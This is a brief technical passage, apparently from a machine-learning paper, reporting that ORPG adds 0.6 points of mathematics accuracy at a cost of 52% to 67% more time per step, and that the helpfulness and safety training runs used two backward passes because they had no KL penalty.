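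ORPG improved accuracy on mathematics by a further 0.6 percentage points over the plain sum, but this required separate gradients and an estimated 52% to 67% more time per step. The helpfulness and safety runs had no KL penalty, so each update needed two backward passes instead of three.
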